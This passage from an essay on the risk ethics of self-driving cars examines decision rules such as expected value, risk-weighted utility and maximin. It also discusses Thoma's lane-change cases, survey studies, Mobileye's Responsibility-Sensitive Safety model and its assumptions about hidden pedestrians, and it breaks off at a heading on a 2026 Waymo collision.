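| Chance that somebody dies | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Worst outcome | One death | Two deaths |
| Highest risk to any one person | 0.3% | 0.1% |

If all lives count equally and nothing else differs, the expected-value rule selects changing lanes. Thoma thinks that many people would stay in lane even after reflection, to rule out killing two, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. She calls this preference pure risk aversion because it doesn't depend on valuing the second life differently from the first.

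Staying is harder to defend than it may first appear, because the table shows that it triples the chance that somebody dies, compared with changing lanes, and puts the whole risk on one person. Even people who want to protect whoever is worst off could disagree about whether to stay. Maximin, which compares the worst outcomes, favours staying. Keeling describes an algorithm by the philosopher Derek Leben that compares each person's chance of survival and favours the act whose lowest chance is highest. Here that is changing lanes, where the lowest chance is 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for staying.

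Another of Thoma's cases is more persuasive. A rescue centre can save one person for certain at one accident, or send its team to another, where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves more people on average, 1.5 rather than 1, but a coordinator who chose to save one person for certain would hardly seem unreasonable. Thoma adds that risk neutrality would require the gamble even if the chance of saving three were only 34%.

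It is less clear how many people share this caution. In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo asked 400 people in the United States about two cases. In one, a ship's captain could attempt a rescue with a 90% chance of saving all 50 people, or save 45 for certain. The other used the same numbers for a toxic gas release. Some participants saw versions with a 10% chance. Participants could answer that the sure option was morally required, that the gamble was, or that either was permissible. Among the 201 who passed an attention check, "the sure option is required" was the least popular answer in both cases.

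The differences were not statistically significant, and about half the participants failed the check. Staying in lane means accepting a worse average to avoid a gamble, but Yeo's options had equal averages, so we can't tell from them how many people would make that trade. Thoma's claim that risk aversion is permissible doesn't require it to be common, but her claim that many people would stay in lane needs better evidence.

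### A hundred thousand lane changes

Thoma then supposes that someone has to choose one policy for 100,000 such situations with independent outcomes. If the cars always stay in lane, the expected number of deaths is 300. She puts the chance of fewer than 250 deaths below 0.1%. A binomial calculation gives about 0.14%, but the difference hardly matters. If the cars always change lanes, the expected number is 200, and the chance of more than 250 is about 0.7%. Staying in lane is now almost certain to kill more people than changing lanes, and Thoma considers it unreasonably risk-averse.

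Repetition doesn't change the averages per lane change, but it matters because the expected difference between the policies grows in proportion to the number of cases, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. Over 1,000 cases, the expected deaths are 3 and 2, but changing lanes would still lead to more deaths about 27% of the time if the two totals are independent. Over 100,000 cases, that chance falls to roughly 1 in 10,000. The argument is much stronger for a regulator who oversees every fleet in a country than for a company testing a few dozen cars.

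The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1963 that refusing a gamble once but accepting many repetitions of it is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. Someone who would refuse the gamble regardless of earlier results would refuse the last of a hundred, then the ninety-ninth for the same reason, and so on back to the first. Thoma replies that nobody in her cases is inconsistent, because two different agents are choosing, a driver who rarely faces such a situation twice and a designer who settles thousands of them at once.

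So the reasonable rule depends on whether the car acts for its user or for a designer or regulator. Thoma uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom the car should act for. To reflect a user's caution, designers could offer adjustable risk settings or, if they don't know the user's attitude to risk, give the car the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

There are arguments for both the individual driver's perspective and the fleet's. Reasonable people disagree about risk, so a liberal state might leave the decision to users. Users may also feel responsible for a collision they witness, and it seems unfair to blame them for a policy that makes sense only across a fleet. Designers, however, decide thousands of cases at once, and they would have to ignore the likely number of deaths to imitate a single cautious driver. But following the average for a whole fleet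 gives companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make, and it can produce choices that a thoughtful driver would reject.

The case for leaving the decision to users is weak in the lane-change example, because the user isn't at risk. A risk setting would let the user's attitude to risk decide which strangers face danger. It is also unclear which choice is cautious, since changing lanes is safer for the person at the roadside and staying is safer for the two people in the other car. A reader of a shorter essay by Thoma raised the related worry that if either option is permissible for a single driver, imitating a driver gives the designer no definite answer.

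In that essay, Thoma suggests that the right perspective may vary with context. Decision theory can show what each perspective recommends, but choosing between them means deciding who should control a risk to other people and who should be accountable for the result.

### When the same fault is in every car

The repetition argument depends on independence, which Thoma states as an assumption. It is plausible for pedestrians, since one person tripping in Leeds does not affect whether another trips in Bristol. It is less plausible for software errors, because every car in a fleet may run the same program. The fault that made Uber's software discard Herzberg's earlier positions would also have been present in other cars running that software.

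Suppose, with invented numbers, that changing lanes is perfectly safe unless the software misjudges the speed of cars coming from behind. There is a 1% chance that it has this fault, and if it does, one lane change in ten kills two people. Each lane change still has a 0.1% chance of killing two people, and the expected number of deaths over 100,000 lane changes is 200. But there is now a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance of about 20,000 deaths. If the cars stay in lane, the total will almost certainly be close to 300.

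A regulator could reasonably prefer about 300 deaths to a 1% chance of 20,000. She could also reasonably prefer the 1% chance because its average is lower, at 200 deaths, but she could no longer say that this choice will almost certainly save lives over the whole fleet. Krügel (2024), in a dissertation also titled *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, reports the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's point that many people would give major disasters disproportionate weight. The expected-value rule does not permit this if utility is proportional to the number of deaths.

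In practice, a company would notice a fault this severe after a few crashes and could ground the fleet. If it did so after the fifth crash, ten people would have died. The danger is greater with faults that affect many cars before anyone can react, such as a software update that fails on the first snowy morning of winter. So a designer who relies on the repetition argument also needs evidence about how errors are correlated and how quickly the company would detect them.

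### What the axioms require

Another way to defend the expected-value rule is to derive it from principles of rational preference, which would apply to a single choice as much as to a hundred thousand. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern produced the best-known derivation in the 1940s, using four axioms about preferences between gambles.

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
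- Transitivity: an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, mixing each with the same chance of some C does not reverse the preference.

They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. If the axioms are requirements of rationality, a designer could say that following expected utility, like avoiding a contradiction, is normative but not moral.

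Independence is the most disputed axiom. Suppose a rescue coordinator can either save one person for certain or take a 10% chance of saving two, an 89% chance of saving one and a 1% chance of saving nobody. If she is cautious, she might choose the certain rescue. But if the choice is between an 11% chance of saving one person and a 10% chance of saving two, she might choose the chance of saving two, since failure is likely either way. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of saving one person removed from both options, so independence requires her to choose the riskier option in both pairs or in neither. The economist Maurice Allais made this kind of example famous in the 1950s, using sums of money.

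Yeo mentions an argument that consistency over time supports expected utility. Suppose chance first decides whether the shared 89% event happens, and the coordinator chooses only if it doesn't. In either pair, she then faces the same choice between saving one person for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of saving two. If she planned to be cautious in one pair and bold in the other, she has to abandon one of her plans. This is a problem for people, who reconsider, but less of a problem for a car, which can simply follow its original policy. Defenders of independence could answer that a rational policy should survive reconsideration. That is a claim about what rationality requires, and the theorem can't prove or refute it.

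A designer can accept all four axioms and still have the car stay in its lane. Thoma distinguishes two readings of utility. On the formal reading, utility is any set of numbers that represents an agent's consistent preferences, so the designer can assign −1 to a crash that kills one person and −3.5 to a crash that kills two. Staying in lane then has an expected utility of −0.003, and changing lanes has one of −0.0035. The car therefore stays, and its preferences satisfy the axioms.

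On the substantive reading, utility measures how good or bad an outcome really is. If two deaths are exactly twice as bad as one, the car must change lanes. But the axioms don't establish that two deaths are twice as bad, which is a moral claim, or that utility must equal moral value. A designer who wants the theorem to forbid staying in lane has to add both assumptions.

Much of the field adopts the substantive reading without argument. Thoma cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard artificial intelligence textbook, which defines a rational agent as one that maximises its expected performance measure. Krügel and Uhl describe patents by Google and later Waymo in which a vehicle compares manoeuvres by multiplying the size of each risk by its probability and adding up the results. The von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem doesn't show that this is the only rational way to drive, though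 it may well be a good one.

The formal reading also has a drawback. A regulator who scored a crash at −1 if it killed one person and −3.5 if it killed two would accept three crashes with one death each to prevent one crash with two. Anyone who defends those scores has to explain to the third victim's relatives why three deaths in separate crashes are better than two in the same crash.

### Fairness, caution and the worst case

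Summing risks can also be unfair. Thoma gives the example of two people, one of whom must suffer a harm. If it would be equally bad for either to suffer it, expected utility theory seems to treat tossing a fair coin as no better than picking one of them, although the coin gives both a chance of avoiding the harm. Keeling's broad definition of an outcome could avoid this problem, because the utility function could distinguish being harmed after a fair lottery from being harmed without one, but someone would then have to decide how much the lottery was worth.

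With independent lane changes, always changing lanes saves a hundred lives on average, but the 200 people who die are not among the 300 who would otherwise have died. The policy moves the danger from people at the roadside to people in cars, and the totals can't settle whether that is justified. One could defend it on the ground that people in cars impose more risk on others, or object that the two people in the other car have done nothing to deserve it.

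Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) offers an alternative to expected utility for people who care about how risks are spread over possible outcomes. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, ranks an act's outcomes from worst to best. It starts with the utility of the worst and adds each improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. For utilities *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, from worst to best, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the value of an act is

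*u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(*p*ₙ) × (*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁).

The function *r* rises from 0 for an impossible event to 1 for a certain one. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², improvements that might not happen count for less, so the agent is risk-averse. In the rescue case, if each life saved has a utility of 1, the certain rescue is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.5² × 3, or 0.75. The agent therefore saves one person for certain, which Thoma thinks a reasonable person might do.

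Squaring doesn't have the same effect in the lane-change case. With a utility of −1 for each death, staying is worth about −0.006 and changing lanes about −0.004, so this risk-averse agent changes lanes too. Squaring roughly doubles the weight of each small risk of harm, so one risk remains about three times the other. If *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ, the agent stays in lane only when *k* is above about 480. Moderate caution may therefore justify the certain rescue without justifying staying in lane. In the earlier example of the child behind a van, squaring still makes the car slow down, and a fourth power makes it drive very slowly.

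Buchak holds that rationality permits a range of risk functions. If she is right, a designer can use decision theory to check whether they are applying a risk function consistently, but not to choose the function. If Buchak is wrong and rationality requires independence, decision theory still doesn't supply the utilities. In both cases the designer has to decide how much strangers' deaths and the risk of them should count.

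Maximin is the extreme at which *r*(*p*) is 0 for every probability below 1. It can be used under complete ignorance, but there is also some case for it more generally if, as some philosophers think, we have a duty to guard against the worst outcome. John Rawls used it to choose principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance, where people don't know their place in society. A rule based on the worst possible outcome has some appeal for autonomous vehicles because a pedestrian hidden from view has no say in how fast the car approaches.

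But ignoring probabilities can lead to very bad choices. In the lane-change case, maximin would keep the car in its lane even if the chance of killing the person at the roadside were 50% and the chance of killing the two people were one in a billion. Repeating the choice makes no difference, since the worst result of 100,000 lane changes is still twice as bad as the worst result of staying. Leben's version avoids this by comparing people's chances of survival, but it ignores how many people are at risk. It would reduce one person's risk of death from 0.30% to 0.29% even if that raised the risk for a hundred others from zero to 0.28%. Keeling also objects that Leben's algorithm requires knowing how many people are involved and what chance each has of surviving.

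### What people choose

If theory permits several rules, designers could ask the public which one to use. Krügel and Uhl showed 1,807 people in Germany a picture of a self-driving car travelling between two other road users. Each participant saw one of 29 situations and could move the car sideways in 99 steps. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. Bars showed the probability of a collision on each side, and the overall probability was lowest in the middle position.

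On average, participants left more room beside whichever of the other vehicles had more people in it, rather than simply minimising the chance of a collision. Each one-unit increase in the ratio of passengers moved the self-driving car about 2.2 steps further from the fuller vehicle if the self-driving car was empty, and about 1.6 steps if participants imagined themselves inside it. The difference was not statistically significant, so participants seemed willing to accept some extra risk themselves to protect a larger number of others. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92% correctly identified the middle as the safest position for their own car. However, this willingness was hypothetical, and participants faced no real risk.

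Cyclists got slightly more room than a car with one passenger, though with one person on each side the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Since every collision was fatal, cyclists' greater vulnerability can't explain the extra room. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the lower risk cyclists impose on others could justify it.

An earlier set of studies by the same researchers, which Krügel summarises, involved 1,011 people in the United States. In the standard trolley case, 92% would divert the trolley from five people to one. When the five had a 1% chance of escaping, 91% still would. When the five had an 80% chance of escaping, so that both options had one expected death, 49% would. The answers were much the same in a version where a self-driving car had at most a 1% chance of hitting road workers. Adding risk therefore changed people's judgements gradually, which counts against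 any claim that it changes them abruptly. But Nyholm and Smids were making a claim about which inferences are valid, and a survey can't refute that.

These results don't show which rule people were following. Those who gave a fuller car more room may have been minimising expected deaths or giving extra weight to large crashes. Designers also can't infer a user's moral attitude to risk from how she treats her own money. In a preprint of the German study, Krügel and Uhl (2022) report that participants would pay an average of only 12.86 euros for a coin toss that paid 100 euros or nothing. This strong risk aversion had no measurable effect on where they placed the car.

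Even a clear result would not justify a rule by itself. Krügel lists objections from other philosophers: surveyed preferences may be racist, they may change as people gain experience of the vehicles, and they come without the arguments needed for an ethical discussion. Following Hansson, the preprint suggests that imposing a risk may be acceptable if a consensus supports it, and that a driving algorithm trained on a representative sample could help to build one. But averaging preferences does not produce a consensus, because someone who wanted the car in the middle hasn't agreed to let it drive closer to her. And of the 4,104 people who began the German survey, only 1,807 answered both control questions correctly and took part, so the result excludes most of those whose agreement would matter.

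The surveys can still be useful. If almost everyone rejects a rule after understanding it, designers should want to know why. Krügel also cites Hansson's warning that being able to measure a risk does not make engineers competent to decide whether it is acceptable, which gives the public a claim to be heard. *Goodness behind a wheel* reports that some writers propose a "hybrid" method that combines laypeople's intuitions with expert judgement. Anyone using it would still need a reason for following one over the other when they conflict.

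### Whether braking is always least risky

Davnall argues that physics makes much of this unnecessary. If a collision is imminent and the obstacle is within the car's stopping distance, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, whoever might be hit. A tyre has limited grip, and any it uses for turning is unavailable for braking. A swerving car therefore hits whatever it hits at a higher speed, or exceeds its tyres' grip and skids. A pedestrian's risk of death is more than twice as high at 50 km/h as at 40 km/h. A skidding car may also spin and hit something side-on. In one set of crash data, impacts at 30 mph killed 3% of drivers in frontal collisions and 25% in collisions on the driver's side.

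This is a strong case against programming cars to choose victims. If braking is at least as good as swerving in every possible world and better in some, the expected-value rule selects braking, and so does Buchak's alternative with any function that gives some weight to every improvement. No one then has to choose between these rules. Davnall also doubts that a car could ever have the information to justify an exception, since it can't reliably count the people in a crowd or tell how frail they are.

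But the physics doesn't show that braking in a straight line is "always least risky", because it can mean certainly hitting someone whom a swerve might miss. Davnall considers an empty car on a flat road when the only pedestrian nearby steps out in front of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that braking in a straight line would certainly hit him, with a 4% chance of killing him. Swerving onto the verge would miss him nine times in ten, but otherwise the car would hit him faster, with a 30% chance of killing him. The swerve's overall chance of killing him would then be 3%, lower than that of braking.

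Davnall would reply that the car can't know such numbers, because they depend on hidden bumps, the grip of the road and which way the pedestrian jumps. That may be true, and it may be a good reason to brake, which means preferring what Davnall calls a known and relatively controlled harm to an option with an open risk of disaster. But calling braking "least risky" presupposes a decision rule for comparing the two options when the probabilities are uncertain. A designer could defend that rule as sensible caution.

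Davnall limits the argument to cases without other moving vehicles, so it doesn't cover Thoma's lane change or a car that might be hit from behind when it brakes. The argument also applies only once a collision is imminent, so it doesn't address how fast the car should approach a place where someone may be hidden.

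## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and its assumptions about hidden road users

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a formal model of safe driving that includes a rule for approaching places where someone may be hidden. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, engineers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted to replace case-by-case judgements about careful driving with rules that anyone could check. If that worked, a developer could show that a car drove safely without defending each trade-off between a pedestrian's safety and a passenger's time.

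Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had a good reason to want a proof. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once every million hours, and the researchers think the public will expect self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. To demonstrate that by testing, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and repeat the test after every change to the planning software.

### Rules that a computer can check

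RSS interprets the duty of care, the principle in tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The model formalises five rules:

1. Don't run into anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

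The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. For a car behind another car in the same lane, it is

*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*₁) − *v*₂² / (2*b*₂),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols have these meanings:

- *v*₁ is the speed of the rear car and *v*₂ the speed of the front car;
- ρ is the rear car's response time;
- *a* is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time;
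- *b*₁ is the least it must then brake;
- *b*₂ is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ at 0.5 seconds, *a* at 2 metres per second squared, *b*₁ at 4 and *b*₂ at 8, the rear car must stay about 40 metres back. The distance rises to about 45 metres if the rear car must allow for the front car braking at 10, and to about 65 if it must allow for the front car stopping instantly.

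When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must start braking at *b*₁ or harder within ρ seconds and continue until the gap is safe again. RSS calls this a proper response. The gap was long enough a moment earlier, so the car can always stop in time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this argument by induction to every later time the gap becomes too short, and adapt it to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. The car calculates an acceleration limit for each road user and obeys the strictest, so a crowded road doesn't produce contradictory instructions.

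*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to prove that cars following the model's rules for distances along the lane don't collide. The proof also carries over to code generated from the model. It is stronger than any result the Stanford or Munich planners could get from simulated scenarios, because it covers every case that satisfies the assumptions. Once somebody has fixed the parameters, investigators can check after a crash whether a car complied. In Tempe, for instance, they could have compared Uber's one-second suppression of braking with the permitted response time.

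The guarantee holds only while the assumptions do. If the front car brakes harder than *b*₂, the rear car may hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that with a higher *b*₂, the model holds in more cases but driving becomes more defensive. They want regulators to choose the values.

### What the car may assume about a hidden pedestrian

The fourth rule covers places the car can't see. The strictest reading would require the car to assume that every hidden position contains a road user moving at the worst possible speed. The car could then never pull out of a side road next to a building, because a vehicle hidden by the building might be coming fast enough to hit it.

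Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) lets an autonomous vehicle rule out two kinds of situation as unreasonable. It can rule out situations in which a hidden road user is moving faster than a set limit. It can also rule out those that could arise only if someone had already broken the rules, such as a stationary car so close in front of a moving one that the moving car couldn't stop in time. The vehicle must be ready for anything else that might be hidden.

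A child behind a parked car is one of the paper's examples of a dangerous occlusion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle it through the limit on speed, which lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian "will not perform a cut-in", meaning that she won't move into its path. That is a generous assumption about a child, and the model doesn't require it. The limits can vary with the place and who has priority, so a regulator could require cars to allow for running children on residential streets but not on motorways.

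Pedestrians in view get more protection. On a residential street they have priority over cars. With a response time of half a second and an acceleration and braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, a stationary pedestrian can move 50 centimetres before stopping, so the car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 metres, although the same parameters produce only about 5. On some other roads the car has priority and doesn't have to allow for a person on the pavement suddenly running out. If she does, and the car is too close to stop, she is responsible under RSS.

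Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that no collisions can occur if all road users follow the rules, even when some are hidden from others. The proof therefore doesn't cover a five-year-old, who can't be expected to follow the rules. It is also less thorough than the proof for following distances. It deals with two road users whose view of each other is blocked by a third, who is responding properly to both. The researchers don't explain how the argument applies when a wall or a fence blocks the view.

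### How the assumption sets the speed

A short calculation shows how much depends on the assumption. A car travelling at speed *v* covers *v*·*t* during its reaction time *t*. If it then brakes at a constant rate *a*, it takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*a*). To stop within a distance *d*, it needs

*v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*.

Solving for *v* gives the highest speed that satisfies this:

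*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*.

Near an occlusion, *d* is the car's distance from the pedestrian when it first sees her. In an example with invented numbers, a camera at the front of the car passes 2 metres out from the side of a parked van, and a pedestrian is waiting beyond the van's far end, half a metre in from the line of that side. By similar triangles, *d* is five times her distance from the end of the van. The car's reaction time is 0.5 seconds, and it brakes at 5 metres per second squared.

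If the designer assumes that pedestrians wait only at a crosswalk 4 metres beyond the van, the car can first detect one from 20 metres away. Its highest safe speed is then 11.9 metres per second, or 43 km/h, at which it covers 5.9 metres before it brakes and 14.1 while braking. If the designer assumes that someone may be waiting 1.5 metres beyond the van, the detection distance falls to 7.5 metres. The highest safe speed falls to 6.5 metres per second, or 23 km/h, with 3.3 metres covered before braking and 4.2 while braking. Changing only the pedestrian's assumed position nearly halves the safe speed.

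If the designer instead assumes that hidden pedestrians never enter the road, the formula imposes no limit and the car can pass at, say, 50 km/h. Suppose a child runs into its path and comes into view 7.5 metres away. The car travels 6.9 metres before it begins to brake, so it has barely slowed when it hits her at about 49 km/h. Even the car designed to allow for people at the crosswalk would hit her at about 40 km/h.

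### Who supplies the values

IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022 by the engineers' professional body IEEE, sets out a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that developers must consider in certain scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), slides from shortly before the standard was published, defines "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". According to IEEE's working group, the standard excludes errors of perception and prediction and doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe. It therefore doesn't cover a pedestrian whom the detector misses in plain view.

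IEEE 2846 specifies what developers must make assumptions about, but leaves others to choose the values. IEEE (2024) issued a separate recommended practice, IEEE 3321, with approaches for identifying reasonably foreseeable values and validating them against "different kinds of performance objectives", which somebody must still choose. When Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied IEEE 2846's method, they expressed the assumptions as limits on how road users move and worked out the numbers themselves. An amendment to the standard approved in 2025 added scenarios and road users, but IEEE notes that it doesn't prescribe how a vehicle should behave when it meets them.

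### Whether "reasonable" is a matter of fact

The definition in the slides makes foreseeability sound measurable but gives no minimum rate. Children run out from behind parked cars at a measurable rate, so by the definition's wording they are reasonably foreseeable. RSS nevertheless permits a car to assume that they won't appear. Surveying how often they do so on a given street wouldn't resolve this, because the disagreement is about how frequent an event must be before drivers have a duty to take any precaution against it.

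Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that the legal standard of reasonable care, another possible basis for the rule, depends on social norms, which change over time and become clearer as courts decide cases. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, likewise treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

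In *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025) propose that software apply a formula used by courts, which requires a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. They object to deriving foreseeability from recorded or simulated behaviour, because rare events may be missing from the data. In their example, a ball rolls into a quiet residential street and a child runs after it. If nobody has simulated this, it would be classed as unforeseeable, although any driver should expect it. The objection only partly applies to the definition in IEEE's slides, since an event can be credible without a measured rate.

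In the example, stopping for the child has a burden of 28,000 and the expected loss is 1,162,965, so the formula classes the event as foreseeable. On a busy highway, where a sudden stop could cause a crash from behind, the burden is 1,878,000 and the expected loss is 868,190, so the formula classes the same event as unforeseeable. The danger of stopping suddenly may be a reason not to do it, but it doesn't make the child harder to foresee. The formula is a version of the expected-value rule, and it tests whether a precaution is worth taking.

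The result also depends heavily on the probability. The neighbourhood figures seem to describe a child who is already running into the road. If a child followed only one ball in a hundred, the expected loss would fall to about 11,600, and a car that kept going would not be at fault under the formula.

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, makes the moral element explicit. It covers hazards from malfunctioning hardware and software, and it defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable according to "valid societal moral concepts". *Risk-based Decision-making Fallacies*, by Johnsen, Dodig Crnkovic and colleagues, concludes that functional-safety standards ultimately depend on applied ethics, and that engineers easily forget this among the technical details. Under ISO 26262, engineers classify a hazard by how often it occurs, how well people could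 control it and how severe the harm might be, and this classification determines which safety measures the system needs. Someone therefore has to compare harms of different severity and judge how much risk may remain.

People differ widely on how much risk is acceptable, and they generally accept risks they have chosen more readily than risks others impose on them. Johnsen and colleagues contrast functional-safety standards, which accept a small number of deaths, with the Vision Zero policy, which holds that no benefit to society can justify a death. They propose that companies state every remaining risk, justify it and plan to reduce it. For a rule about hidden pedestrians, a company would have to state which possible pedestrians its cars don't slow down for and why.

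A car can also hit a hidden child while everything in it works as designed. Engineers study such hazards under the heading of safety of the intended functionality. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) uses this approach for a car passing parked vehicles, and treats the specification as defective if it omits which hidden areas may contain pedestrians. It leaves out numerical risk assessment because the method can be demonstrated without it. A company applying the method to a real car would need to decide how much risk was acceptable.

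Mobileye itself comes close to accepting that this decision is normative. It describes a residential road with parked vehicles on both sides, where the safest car would drive slowly enough to stop for a child on a very fast electric bike. Mobileye says no human drives like that because society balances safety against efficiency by deciding what risk is reasonable. It wants regulators to define that balance formally. Everyone could then use RSS to reach the same answer about whether a car had complied, but regulators would still have to decide how much danger to a child is acceptable to avoid a given delay.

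Mobileye contrasts driving decisions with perception, where it thinks fewer mistakes always make a better car. Whether someone is in the road is a matter of fact, but a developer who moves a detection threshold trades misses for false alarms. Mobileye also aims for driving decisions that never fail, which it can hope for only because it counts failures relative to RSS's assumptions. If a car complies with RSS and hits a child who has run out from behind a van, its driving decisions have not failed by this measure.

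### Objections to ignoring what is unlikely

The assumption that hidden pedestrians stay where they are works like a de minimis rule, because it leaves the possibility that they move entirely out of the decision. Philosophers have another objection to such rules, apart from the problem of whether to count risk per pass or across the fleet.

Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines that you pick a painkiller for a friend at random from ten million pills and ignore any outcome less likely than 1 in 5 million. If one pill is poisonous, the chance of picking it is 1 in 10 million, so you may ignore it. If ten are poisonous, the chance of poisoning your friend is 1 in a million, which you can't ignore. But if you count each poisonous pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of 1 in 10 million, and you may ignore all ten.

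Grouping equally bad outcomes does not always prevent this. If the first poisonous pill would kill one person, the second two, and so on up to ten, the outcomes are separate again, so the rule permits handing over a pill in this deadlier case and forbids it in the milder one. Dividing the outcomes as finely as possible also fails, because each harmless pill then falls below the cut-off too, leaving no outcomes to compare.

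A planner could run into this problem just by recalculating often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a child running out while a car passes a van, and that the planner ignores any chance below 1 in 20,000. The car should take the child into account. But if passing the van takes four seconds and the planner decides ten times a second, the chance in each interval is about 1 in 400,000, so the planner can ignore the child in all forty decisions.

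RSS avoids this particular problem because it excludes a type of behaviour, moving out from behind an obstruction, and the type stays the same however finely one divides the time. Smith defends a similar cut-off based on how abnormal an outcome is, meaning how much explanation it would need. Drawing a particular poisonous pill from a pile needs no special explanation, so on this view one can't ignore any of the ten.

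This view may not support what RSS assumes about children. Smith mentions someone running out right in front of the car as one possible explanation for a fatal accident on a short drive, which suggests that such an event would be abnormal on an ordinary trip. But a child appearing between two parked cars beside a playground would need no special explanation. A cut-off based on abnormality would therefore have to vary from street to street, and somebody would have to judge how much explanation an event must need to count as abnormal.

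A strong practical argument for cut-offs is that a car allowing for everyone who might be hidden would crawl down any street with parked vehicles, delaying the buses and ambulances behind it. In the van example, a pedestrian could be waiting just 10 centimetres beyond the van. The car would first see her from half a metre away, so to be sure of stopping it could go no faster than about 3 km/h, which is slower than walking.

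Such a car would have trouble on motorways too, because it would have to keep much farther back than drivers commonly do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that, at 30 metres per second, it would have to stay about 45 metres behind the vehicle ahead to allow for a stationary one hidden in front of it.

This shows that a car has to accept some risk to people it can't see, but not how much. Slowing from 50 to 23 km/h over the last 20 metres before a pedestrian's possible position adds less than two seconds, assuming the speed changes instantly. A planner could also accept some risk without ignoring it, by using the expected-value rule. Mobileye would object that this requires predicting human behaviour, which it considers unworkable, and that a model based on fixed worst cases can offer a proof. Those are serious advantages, but they are reasons to have clear limits, not to set limits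 that give no weight to a hidden child.

### Recent criticism and extensions

*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) keeps the structure of RSS and uses it to assess driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle. RSS suits this purpose because response time is one of its parameters. In the van example, an extra 0.2 seconds of delay would reduce the safe speed from 23 to 21 km/h. Engineers can measure a network delay, but they cannot establish where a car must expect children by measurement alone.

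*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) also criticizes RSS for assigning responsibility in a way that can be problematic when a vehicle helps other road users by departing from the proper response. The paper instead models causal responsibility by how one road user affects the actions open to another. On such a measure, a car that passes a van at 50 km/h and hits a child might share responsibility even if it complied with RSS, because its speed leaves her almost no chance to get out of the way.

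*Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) trains a braking system for crossings that the car can't fully see. Its designers rate a pedestrian on the road as a high risk, and a hidden zebra crossing or a pedestrian who has just disappeared from view as a medium risk. The more of these factors are present, the more the training favours safety over efficiency. The medium rating reflects the designers' view of how much a possible hidden pedestrian should count.

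*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tests a planner in simulation against five kinds of pedestrian, including one who hesitates, one who turns back, and one who rushes out from behind an obstruction when the car is already close. RSS would let the car assume that nobody rushes out like this, but the paper counts a collision with that pedestrian against the planner like any other. The main safety measure is the percentage of runs that end in a collision, so a planner's score partly depends on how often the researchers include that pedestrian.

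## The January 2026 collision near a Santa Monica school and the human benchmark

A company could try to avoid defending any particular assumption about hidden pedestrians by comparing its cars with human drivers. It might argue that if the cars are at least as safe, nobody has to decide how cautiously a car should drive where a child may be hidden, because society already accepts human driving. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, made this kind of comparison after one of its cars hit a child in January 2026.

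### What happened on 24th Street

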